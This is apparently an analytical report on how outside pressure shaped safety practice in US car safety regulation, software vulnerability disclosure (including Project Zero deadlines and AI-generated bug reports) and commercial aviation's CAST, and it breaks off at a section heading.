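Nader had been making the case against the carmakers since April 1959, when he published the article "The Safe Car You Can't Buy". Some people in government were also interested in the subject before his book appeared. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who published a similar article the same month as Nader's, later became an assistant secretary of labor and in 1964 hired Nader as a part-time consultant at $50 a day. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety in March 1965, eight months before the book came out.

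Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* argued that in a crash, the car first hits something and then the people inside hit the car, and that carmakers could do a great deal about the second collision even if drivers never improved. Nader also attacked the safety organizations that concentrated on drivers, which he said the car and insurance industries financed as a cheap alternative to building safer vehicles. He accused insurers of knowing about dangerous designs for years and of accepting confidential payments from manufacturers for some claims.

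Nader's best-known target was GM's Corvair, which he said tended to break away at the rear and roll over. This was one of his weaker claims, as federal engineers who tested the early Corvair some years later found that it handled about as well as comparable cars of its time. But the argument for crashworthy cars did not depend on the Corvair. Nader told Ribicoff's committee in February 1966 that people who make mistakes, and the innocent people they hit, should have a "second line of defense". He said that a car's design is easier to control than drivers' behaviour and lasts longer. He also cited government research that most accidents involve ordinary, responsible drivers working near the limits of their ability.

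GM had meanwhile hired a lawyer, who used private detectives to look for something to discredit Nader. They asked his friends and relatives why he was not married and whether he was anti-Semitic. After his testimony, two men followed him into a Senate office building, where a guard became suspicious. When the committee's chief counsel heard about it, he told Senator Ribicoff that he thought "a strong auto safety bill has been passed". On 9 March GM admitted to a "routine investigation", and on 22 March its president, James Roche, apologized at a nationally televised hearing. Nader's book, until then a steady seller, became a bestseller. GM later paid Nader $425,000 to settle a lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing, and he promised to spend what was left after expenses on monitoring the company.

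The scandal made the law stronger, but President Johnson had already sent Congress his proposals on 2 March, a week before GM's admission. Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reported that carmakers still opposed legislation and insisted they could set better standards for themselves. The Senate passed its bill 76–0 in June, and the House passed the bill in August with no votes against. According to the University of Delaware Library, the Act that Johnson signed on 9 September was much stricter than his administration's first version. *Automotive News*, the industry's newspaper, announced that the law had stripped carmakers of their freedom.

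### What the campaign depended on

The advocates could not punish carmakers themselves by refusing to insure a car or withholding a label, so they had to persuade Congress to create a penalty. It helped that the death toll was visible. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, in accidents that police recorded and newspapers reported, and Johnson could warn that the number would reach 100,000 by 1975. Published research also helped, because people outside the industry could use it to argue that known designs would save lives. Without it, the carmakers could have replied that nothing better was feasible.

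An earlier attempt suggests that deaths and research were not enough. Congressman Roberts of Alabama began hearings on car safety in 1956, when the death toll was already close to 40,000 a year. The most important law that followed covered only cars the federal government bought. Ten years later, the advocates also had a scandal that made GM, the country's largest carmaker, look like a bully. But Congress was also more receptive by then and was passing many other consumer laws, so it is impossible to say how far the Act would have got if GM had left Nader alone.

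### Who wrote the first standards

Congress gave the new safety agency, which later became NHTSA, only until the end of January 1967 to issue initial standards, and told it to base them on existing ones. The agency proposed its steering column rule in December 1966 and adopted it two months later. Its director, William Haddon, later ran IIHS.

Bunch and Kubacki traced the sources of 22 original standards for passenger cars. Sixteen drew on the purchasing rules of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys the government's cars. The GSA had written those rules in 1964 on instructions from Congress. One of the 16, on lighting, also used a standard from the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body, and two others came from the society's standards alone. The rest included a rule on window glass from a private standards association, a rule on seat belts from the Commerce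 Department, and a requirement to install belts that followed existing industry practice. The agency also had a list of proposals from the carmakers' trade association, which had selected measures that its members could meet with existing technology and factories.

The GSA's rules also drew on work done outside the government. Its steering column rule grew out of the research at Cornell, and GM had done the original development. When the federal regulator later copied that rule, every GM car and some Chryslers already met it. Outsiders supplied part of the evidence and all of the political pressure, while producers supplied much of the engineering. The government turned this work into rules, first as a large customer and then as a regulator. The regulator could penalize violations, and car buyers and taxpayers paid the costs.

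According to Bunch and Kubacki, the industry supported all of these standards except a rule about wheel nuts and hub caps, which it considered frivolous. But that assessment came about ten years later from Arch Doty, who had monitored safety standards for the carmakers' association. At the time, carmakers sued over the first version of a rule on protecting occupants from the car's interior, and the agency replaced it with one the two sides had worked out together. Ford wrote to Haddon in January 1967 that it fully supported the purpose of the Act but that manufacturers could not meet many of the standards in the time allowed.

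Rules that mostly codified existing practice still mattered for companies that lagged behind, including foreign ones. In September 1969 a contractor for the agency crash-tested a Fiat coupe in Los Angeles. According to T2M's *Maintaining Safety Through Regulatory Enforcement*, the coupe badly failed the limit on how far the steering column could move back towards the driver. The agency investigated for a year, and Fiat recalled thousands of vehicles. GM's voluntary work on steering columns could not have made Fiat recall those vehicles.

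### How many lives the technology saved

The fullest estimate of the benefits is NHTSA's own. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated that these technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. He started from NHTSA's separate studies of individual devices, most of which compared deaths in cars built just before and just after a model received the device. He then used those results and the number of people who had died to estimate how many more would have died without the devices.

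His example begins with 1,000 drivers who would die in a certain kind of frontal crash in cars with 1960 technology:

- Energy-absorbing steering columns cut these deaths by 12.1 per cent, leaving 879.
- Lap-and-shoulder belts, if every driver wears one, cut the remaining deaths by 42 per cent, leaving 510.
- Airbags cut those by 25.3 per cent, leaving 381.

If the records for modern cars show 381 such deaths, working backwards through the same steps implies that the three devices saved another 619 drivers. Kahane did this for every recorded death of a car or light-truck occupant from 1975 onwards, extended the calculation back to 1960, and made smaller additions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. He calls one step a "leap of faith" because nobody can identify the particular people a belt saved. Removing the devices in a different order would change the number of lives credited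 to each device but not the total.

Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives, more than half, and steering columns for almost 80,000. The biggest increase came between 1984 and 1988, when the number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 to about 11,300. States had begun to require people to wear the belts already in their cars, while the cars themselves had not changed much. Part of the gain from the 1966 Act therefore depended on later laws aimed at drivers.

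The total is not an estimate of what the Act achieved, because Kahane counts equipment that carmakers fitted before a standard required it, and some that no standard ever required. Improved door locks, for instance, saved 42,135 lives, but manufacturers had generally introduced them in the 1960s under industry standards that the government later adopted. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer figure of more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019, with benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of roughly $1 trillion. That announcement attributes the whole total to the standards, although the underlying report's title refers to technologies and their associated standards.

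Nader claimed even more on the Act's fiftieth anniversary. In Common Dreams (2016), he called the fall in deaths from 5.50 per hundred million vehicle miles in 1966 to 1.07 in 2014 an "astounding success for a federal safety program". Kahane's figures suggest that vehicle technology accounts for about half of the improvement. The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent from 1960 to 2012. Vehicle technology, including greater use of belts, cut the risk to 44 per cent of its 1960 level. Everything else, such as better roads, better medicine, less drunk driving and an older population of drivers, cut it to 43 per cent. Multiplied together, the two effects leave about 19 per cent of the original risk, which matches the 81 per cent fall.

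### Peltzman's objection

Kahane's estimate assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged this assumption in 1975, concluding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He reasoned that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to avoid one and will drive faster or less carefully. In the summary of his argument in Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), the standards benefited people inside cars, but additional deaths among people outside them cancelled the gain.

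Whether this matters depends on how strongly drivers respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that new equipment cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20 per cent. If drivers then have 25 per cent more crashes, as many drivers die as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and pedestrians are worse off. If they have only 5 per cent more crashes, drivers' deaths still fall by 16 per cent.

Peltzman compared actual deaths with a statistical forecast of deaths without the regulations, and critics attacked the forecast. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* argued that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones, and that his equations were too unstable to predict anything. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation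 and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

Peltzman's idea has lasted better than his result. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting behaviour, though mainly by using population totals, which cannot show how individual drivers changed. In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman now calls his original study "primitive" and says he would tell an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He stands by the theory, which he says his critics accept, and says the remaining dispute is about the size of the response.

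Kahane's later figures make a complete offset unlikely, at least for people in cars. Peltzman had little benefit to detect in the early 1970s. Many older cars were still on the road, and Kahane estimates that technology prevented only 3 to 7 per cent of occupants' deaths between 1970 and 1974, just as a very large generation was learning to drive. From 1983 to 2012, technology and belt use halved the risk. If drivers had cancelled that gain by taking more chances, the part of the death rate that depends on other factors would have had to double, but it fell by about a sixth. Less drunk driving and better medicine could have masked a partial offset, and these figures do not cover pedestrians.

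### From new rules to recalls

The Act let the agency require technology that carmakers had not yet adopted, but the agency used this power less and less. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, show that by the mid-1980s it had largely given up writing rules and was recalling defective vehicles instead. Courts had repeatedly ruled against its standards before they took effect, while upholding its recalls. Congress sent similar signals, and the Reagan administration's programme of regulatory relief reinforced this shift.

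A recall is a weaker way to improve safety. It makes a company repair cars that have a defect or break an existing standard, but it does not require the next model to be any safer. The agency also struggled to tighten its existing standards. In 1970 it proposed testing steering columns at 20 mph instead of 15 and lowering the maximum force they could exert on the driver's chest. Every manufacturer objected, and the agency dropped the plan. It also dropped three proposals to broaden its rule on windshields. After the energy crisis of 1973, the industry also argued that safety equipment made cars heavier and increased fuel use, raising this in almost every proceeding where it was remotely relevant.

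Bunch and Kubacki's account suggests one reason resistance grew. The first standards had mostly required things somebody in the industry already knew how to build. Later rules came more often from the agency's own staff, and Doty thought four of the next ten were of doubtful value or a nuisance. Doty was an industry man, but his view fits the court record, because an agency has to prove more when it requires something new.

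The hardest fight was over automatic protection, meaning airbags or belts that fasten themselves. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to start fitting one or the other in their 1982 models. In 1981, under President Reagan, NHTSA cancelled the order. It reasoned that most manufacturers would choose automatic belts that people could detach, and that many people would detach them. State Farm, a large car insurer, and an association of insurers went to court to defend the rule. They had a commercial reason, since they paid for many of the injuries.

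In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled for the insurers. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily, because it had not considered requiring airbags alone, an obvious answer if detachable belts were the problem. The Court told the agency to reconsider and give proper reasons, but did not order it to restore the rule. Insurers, whom Nader had accused of protecting the carmakers, had become the rule's most effective defenders, but they could defend it in court only because the 1966 Act had given them a federal decision to challenge.

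In 1984 the government issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection from the 1987 model year. The rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws, which gave carmakers a reason to campaign for such laws. Many states passed seat belt laws, which contributed to the rise in belt use that Kahane found so valuable. But too few of the laws met the conditions, so the rule stayed in force. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

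## Security researchers' disclosure and software makers' practices

The car safety advocates needed Congress to create a penalty for unsafe designs, but people who find flaws in software can penalize the maker directly by publishing what they find. Over about 25 years, they used that power to establish coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker about a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Most large software makers now accept this arrangement, including some that once fought it.

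A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another person's files or taking over a computer. Almost every large program has some. The maker fixes one by releasing a patch, a change to the code that users have to install.

### Why a maker may leave a flaw open

Software licences usually disclaim liability for flaws, so most of the loss from an attack falls on users. Suppose, with invented figures, that repairing a flaw promptly costs the maker $400,000, because it must take engineers off a new product. If it waits a year, there is a 10 per cent chance that attackers will find the flaw themselves. An attack would cost users $20 million but the maker only $1 million in lost sales. Waiting costs users an expected $2 million and the maker $100,000, which is less than the cost of the repair, so the maker waits. Users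 cannot punish it for waiting, since they don't know that the flaw exists.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, generalizes the argument with a mathematical model. In the model, a vendor typically patches later than would be best for society. A public body can speed up the patch by giving the vendor less time before disclosing the flaw.

### From private reports to deadlines

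In November 1988 a self-copying program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers reported flaws privately to CERT, which told the software's maker and usually published nothing until a patch was ready. This let makers control when flaws became public, and researchers complained that some makers took very long to fix them or did nothing.

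Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, gave security researchers an alternative called full disclosure, which meant publishing all the details of a flaw at once, sometimes with working attack code. Software makers then had to fix the flaw quickly, but users were exposed until the patch arrived. By 2000 some researchers were writing compromise policies. One, known as Rain Forest Puppy, gave makers five working days to respond to a report before he considered publishing. CERT adopted a 45-day disclosure deadline the same year.

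Microsoft was hostile to full disclosure. After the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through its web server software in 2001, Microsoft security manager Scott Culp blamed researchers who had published details of the flaws. Microsoft had released patches before either worm appeared, but many customers had not installed them. The research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for a different web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told his staff to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train its developers and review old code, and it later made a set of secure development practices compulsory.

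Microsoft wrote those practices itself, so the producer set the norm. The pressure to adopt them came from outside, partly through disclosure, but the worms and the risk of losing customers probably influenced Microsoft more than any researcher's disclosure policy.

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had for more than a decade let software makers decide when flaws were disclosed. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The new team gave every maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it was published. It soon published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products that had missed the deadline, which caused a dispute. In February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for makers that commit to a release date for a fix (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes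 Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015).

### One flaw from report to publication

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, includes a flaw in Apple's system libraries that shows how the process works:

1. On 27 February 2026 Project Zero sent Apple a private technical description. The 90-day deadline fell on 28 May.
2. Under a trial that began in 2025, the team announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, naming the maker, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details.
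3. Apple released a fix on 11 May, after 73 days.
4. The policy gives users 30 days to install a fix, which made the full report due for publication around 10 June.

If Apple had missed the deadline, the report would have become public on 28 May, unless Apple had committed to releasing a fix by 11 June.

Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, wanted the early notice to help companies further down the supply chain. A chip maker may have a patch ready that the phone makers using its chip haven't yet included in their updates. If the phone makers know a patch is coming, they can ask for it.

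### How much pressure speeds up fixes

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether disclosure makes vendors patch faster. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and controlled for differences such as a flaw's severity. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on a given day. For example, raising the daily chance from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Vendors also responded more slowly when someone other than CERT had disclosed the flaw.

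The result depends heavily on the statistical model. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the study's available data, from 2001 to 2003, and found that vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner. The blog suggests that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, it concludes that privately reported flaws took about 35 per cent longer to fix. But this conclusion seems to be backwards, because the positive number it found means faster patching in this type of model. The reanalysis doesn't support the original study, but it is too rough to overturn it.

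According to Project Zero's own, more recent figures, makers fixed 96.9 per cent of the flaws it reported from February 2015 to July 2025 within the deadline or the grace period, and the team published 60 flaws that had no patch. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, analysed 376 reports from 2019 to 2021 and found that the average time to fix fell from 67 days to 52. Over those three years, Microsoft averaged 83 days, Apple 69, Google 44 and Linux, the open-source operating system, 25.

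Most of the fall came from a mixed group of other makers, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Schoen concedes that this may be because the researchers looked at different products. Apple improved by only seven days and Microsoft by nine. According to the team's list, makers had fixed 57 of the 2026 reports by 3 November that year, in an average of 48 days. That average excludes 44 open reports still within their deadline and six overdue ones, so it will probably rise.

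These numbers show that makers can usually meet a 90-day deadline. They are weaker evidence of how quickly makers fix the average flaw, since makers may, Schoen thinks, act faster on reports from a trusted team that is certain to publish. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Some of the faster fixes may therefore have delayed work on other researchers' reports, which might have described worse flaws.

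### Whether publication arms attackers

Culp objected that publishing a flaw helps people who want to exploit it. Project Zero accepts that some attackers wait for publications, but replies that attackers often know about the same flaws already, so silence protects users less than it seems to. A typical report also describes only one of several flaws an attacker would need, and anyone skilled enough to do the remaining work could usually find a substitute for the published flaw. The team therefore judges that its few publications of unfixed flaws have had little short-term effect either way. However, it is judging its own policy, and nobody can count the attacks that silence would have prevented.

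A deadline can still protect users even if publication helps attackers, because it gives researchers bargaining power. In the invented example, suppose that publishing an unfixed flaw raises the chance of an attack from 10 to 50 per cent. An attack would also now cost the maker $3 million in sales, because customers would learn that it had had three months' notice. If it missed the deadline, the maker would expect to lose $1.5 million. A prompt fix costs $400,000, so the maker fixes the flaw.

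If the maker misses the deadline, users' expected loss rises from $2 million to $10 million. The policy therefore helps users as long as makers miss fewer than one deadline in five. If half the makers would have fixed their flaws promptly without any threat, the limit falls to one in ten. Makers have missed about one in 32 of Project Zero's deadlines. The dollar figures are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how often makers meet the deadline and how much publication adds to the danger when they don't. Hurried patches could also be worse, although in Arora, Telang and Xu's model more time does not always produce a better patch.

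### A producer that examines its rivals

Project Zero is hard to classify as an insider or an outsider. Google employs its researchers and sells its own software, but it did not make Windows or the iPhone. Of the 376 reports Schoen counted, 26 per cent went to Microsoft, 23 per cent to Apple and 16 per cent to Google itself. The team is an outsider to most of its targets, but it has a rich employer that gains when its rivals look careless.

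Google limits this conflict of interest by applying the same deadline to everyone, including itself. But according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, Google took about 200 days to fix three flaws in BigWave, a component of its phones. Five of the six overdue reports in November 2026 concerned Google's Pixel phones or its Android system. The public list makes it easier to check whether the team is even-handed, though outsiders cannot tell which flaws it chose not to look for.

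Anyone can buy a phone and study it, so Google's researchers did not need to build an operating system to influence Apple. They did need skill and salaries, which Google pays from its other businesses. The volunteers who posted to Bugtraq had established the threat of publication two decades earlier, without Google's money or a product of their own. Researchers set the disclosure norm, supplied the evidence and enforced the norm by publishing, while producers developed the engineering practices that followed and paid for the repairs.

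### Legal threats and rewards

Makers could also try to silence researchers, because two American laws exposed ordinary security research to lawsuits or prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids unauthorized access to computers, and a 1998 copyright law forbids breaking digital locks. In 2001 the recording industry threatened the Princeton professor Edward Felten over a paper on flaws in its copy protection. The network equipment maker Cisco sued the researcher Michael Lynn in 2005 after he gave a talk about its products. In 2008 Boston's transit authority persuaded a judge to stop three students from presenting flaws in its fare system, though another judge lifted the order ten days later.

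The US government later reduced both risks. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions to the copyright law, approved one for good-faith security research. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge such research under the computer fraud law. Companies can still sue researchers for breach of contract, though many makers now promise not to sue those who follow rules the makers themselves write and publish.

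Bug bounties, which are payments for reported flaws, gave researchers another reason to cooperate. Netscape offered them in 1995, Google in 2010 and Microsoft, after long resistance, in 2013. Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Bounties can also weaken the norm, since many programmes pay only if the researcher stays silent until the maker agrees to publication. The maker then controls the timing, as it did in CERT's early years.

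### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has made part of this custom law. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

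Researchers and customers can trigger this deadline. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, says that a customer's complaint or a news story can make a manufacturer "aware", and that the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from ENISA, the EU agency that runs the reporting system, says that organizations that look after open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, must report only to the extent that they take part in a product's development.

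The new duty is narrower than the researchers' norm. It excludes routine bugs and flaws that the maker patches before anyone exploits them, as TechTarget explains, and the reports go to authorities rather than the public. But the sanction no longer depends on a researcher's willingness to publish. A manufacturer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From December 2027 manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and fix vulnerabilities without delay, though the Act sets no 90-day limit. There is some evidence that law can speed up repairs. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure.

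### When AI finds the flaws

The 90-day deadline suited a time when an expert needed weeks to find a serious flaw. AI made reports easy to produce, and at first many of them were worthless. In early 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, ended the project's bounty for reporting flaws because invented ones were exhausting his team. The quality of reports then improved sharply. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes reports that are mostly accurate but rarely come with a fix. Each takes his team hours or days to assess, though a confirmed flaw is usually quick to repair.

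Other projects describe a similar load. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called its security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people with the same tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

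The largest public count comes from Anthropic, which uses its models to search open-source software and has outside firms check the findings. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The 90-day window set by its policy had run out by late August for all the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60 per cent of those flaws still had no known patch in November.

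Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true share of unfixed flaws is lower, but it would have to be much lower to match the 3 per cent that Project Zero's makers missed. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because maintainers typically acknowledged the early reports within about five hours, according to a security vendor's study described in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Project Zero deals mostly with companies that can assign paid engineers to a repair. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a threat to publish does not give them more time to make repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

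AI also weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret while the maker works on it, because if one person's tool can find the flaw, somebody else's may soon find it too. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, says his project is gradually abandoning such embargoes because they are pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's related argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. That undercuts Project Zero's reply to Culp, which relied on attackers needing skill and time to use a report. Keeping a flaw secret and publishing it have both become more dangerous, and only faster repair reduces both risks.

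AI developers now write disclosure rules for other people's software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* argues that the practice will become necessary as AI gets better at finding flaws, but the company left its timelines open-ended by default, without the deadline that Project Zero relies on. Anthropic at first required the partners testing its Mythos model to keep their findings inside the programme, but relaxed that rule in May, Quartz (2026) reported. The companies have this influence because they built the models that find the flaws, which gives some support to the view that building brings influence. But they are outsiders to the software they examine, and they depend on its maintainers to repair it.

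Bug bounty programmes have started to change what they reward. Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million for a kind of flaw that AI struggles to find, cut its standard Chrome rewards, and gave extra consideration to reports with a suggested fix. It also stopped accepting new reports to its open-source bounty from 1 October and will review the programme in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

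Others are trying to reduce the work for maintainers. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, and at least five industry groups have announced efforts to help secure open-source software. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot on six projects in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports.

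## Joint government and industry safety teams in commercial aviation

Manufacturers, airlines, unions and the regulator agree on safety measures for American commercial aviation within one body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). This differs from software, where researchers put pressure on makers from outside by publishing flaws. The risk of dying on an American airliner fell steeply in the ten years after CAST was founded in 1997, although it is hard to say how much of the fall CAST caused.

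### Thirteen accidents in thirty months

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In AeroSafety World (2007), Robert Matthews, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analyst who took part in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), recalls a crisis of public confidence. The airlines shared a reputation, much as the nuclear utilities did when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because a frightened passenger may stop flying instead of switching airlines.

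In February 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years and urged the FAA and the industry to write a joint plan. A group of manufacturers and airlines was already working on its own strategy, and the FAA and NASA joined the group. They then brought in the Defense Department and the pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, believing the plan would not work without them.

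CAST has one co-chair from industry and one from government. Its members have included Boeing, Airbus, the engine makers and the airlines' associations, while the flight attendants' union had only observer status in 2007. Each member sends a senior official who can commit the organization to specific actions. Taking part is voluntary, but once the members agree on a measure, they expect everyone to support it. Nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. This rule lets an airline admit a problem in front of its rivals and its regulator, but also makes CAST's work hard for outsiders to check.

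CAST cannot fine anyone, but the FAA can turn its recommendations into regulations. A company that rejects a voluntary measure may therefore have to adopt it later.

### From accident reports to a ranked plan

CAST began with the three types of accident that killed the most people. One was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. The team's work on it set the pattern:

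1. CAST compiled a common record of US airline accidents from 1987 to 1996 that had killed someone or destroyed the aircraft, and assigned each to a single type.
2. An analysis team studied ten well-documented crashes from several countries. It wrote out the sequence of events in each and identified what people had done wrong or failed to do.
3. The team proposed 106 interventions and estimated how effective each would be.
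4. A separate implementation team asked six questions about each intervention. Was it technically possible? Could someone pay for it? Would it work in daily operations? Could the industry finish it on time? Could it avoid a lengthy regulatory process? Would the public accept it?
5. CAST approved a short list of projects, each with a schedule, a cost and a named organization responsible for every action. A permanent data team ranked the projects and tracked their progress.

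Later teams proposed 192 interventions to prevent accidents during approach and landing, and 292 to prevent loss of control in flight. CAST combined the strongest ones into broader projects, such as better pilot training or new cockpit displays. By October 2007 it had adopted 65 projects and completed 40.

The six questions kept the plan realistic, but they also favoured measures that companies could adopt without a new rule. Matthews argues that the proposals CAST left out would have been prohibitively expensive and added little safety. That may well be right, but some of the people who judged the cost worked for the organizations that would have had to pay it.

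An invented example shows how the ranking works. Suppose the record contains three accidents. The first killed everyone aboard and has a severity score of 100, the second killed fewer people and scores 40, and the third only wrecked the aircraft and scores 10. The total is 150 points. CAST is considering two measures:

- A terrain alarm would have had an 80 per cent chance of preventing the first accident and a 50 per cent chance of preventing the second. Airlines will fit it to 90 per cent of their aircraft, so it removes 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 90 points, or 60 per cent of the risk.
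- A landing course would have had a 30 per cent chance of preventing the second accident and a 60 per cent chance of preventing the third. Half the pilots will take it, so it removes 0.5 × (0.3 × 40 + 0.6 × 10) = 9 points, or 6 per cent of the risk.

Together, the alarm and the course remove about 64 per cent of the risk. This is less than the sum of their separate effects, 66 per cent, because both would sometimes have prevented the same accident. If the alarm costs $300 million and the course $10 million, the course removes three times as much risk per dollar, but the alarm removes far more risk in total.

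The result depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If the alarm is only half as effective as they think, it removes 30 per cent of the risk instead of 60. Weighting by severity also gives a low rank to hazards that injure many people but kill few. Turbulence had killed four people in 50 years but caused the largest share of serious injuries, especially among flight attendants. CAST set up a turbulence team in late 1999, but the resulting projects did not start until 2003.

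### Two figures for the fall in risk

Matthews reports a 73 per cent reduction in risk by the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year. CAST's data team used a model to produce this figure, estimating how much of the past risk CAST's measures had removed. The figure is the sum of many judgements like those in the example, so it is not independent evidence that the judgements were right.

The FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) reports a larger reduction in fatality risk, 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. One passage credits CAST's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, while another credits CAST's approach alone. The U.S. Aviation Safety Team's *CAST Safety Enhancements* also attributes the 83 per cent reduction to CAST's measures, but dates it to 2007.

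The broader explanation is more plausible. In 2000, for example, the FAA made terrain warning equipment compulsory on airliners, so part of the gain in CAST's first area of work came from a binding rule. Chance may also have contributed, because the industry founded CAST after an unusually bad run of accidents, and accidents tend to become less frequent after such a run even if nothing is done.

Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), had warned early on that it would be hard to tell what was working. The GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) reviewed Safer Skies, the wider FAA initiative that included CAST's work. Five of the initiative's teams had begun to put measures in place, but only one had a way to judge whether the measures were reducing the problem they addressed and were worth their cost. The system for tracking commercial projects was not detailed enough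 to show their progress. The FAA, its parent department and the initiative had not agreed on how to measure progress towards the 80 per cent goal.

GAO noted that fatal airline accidents are too rare to show whether any one measure works. US commercial aviation averaged six a year from 1994 to 1996. A measure that prevents one in twenty would avoid an accident about every three years, while chance alone can easily move the yearly count up or down by two or three. GAO wanted the teams to use other indicators instead. It made this criticism when most projects had barely started. CAST later tracked them more closely, but this tracking shows only that a company has adopted a measure.

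Joint bodies can also set themselves easy targets. The Safer Skies committee for general aviation, which is mostly private flying, aimed to limit fatal accidents to 350 in 2007 instead of adopting the 80 per cent goal. That was about 20 per cent below the number expected by then. Its interim target of 379 a year allowed fatal accidents to rise from the 354 recorded in 1999.

CAST's members had a financial reason to carry out its plan. CAST's own data team estimated the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the eventual savings at more than $670 million a year. If those estimates are even roughly right, the plan paid for itself, as does much of what INPO asks for.

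### Why pilots report their own mistakes

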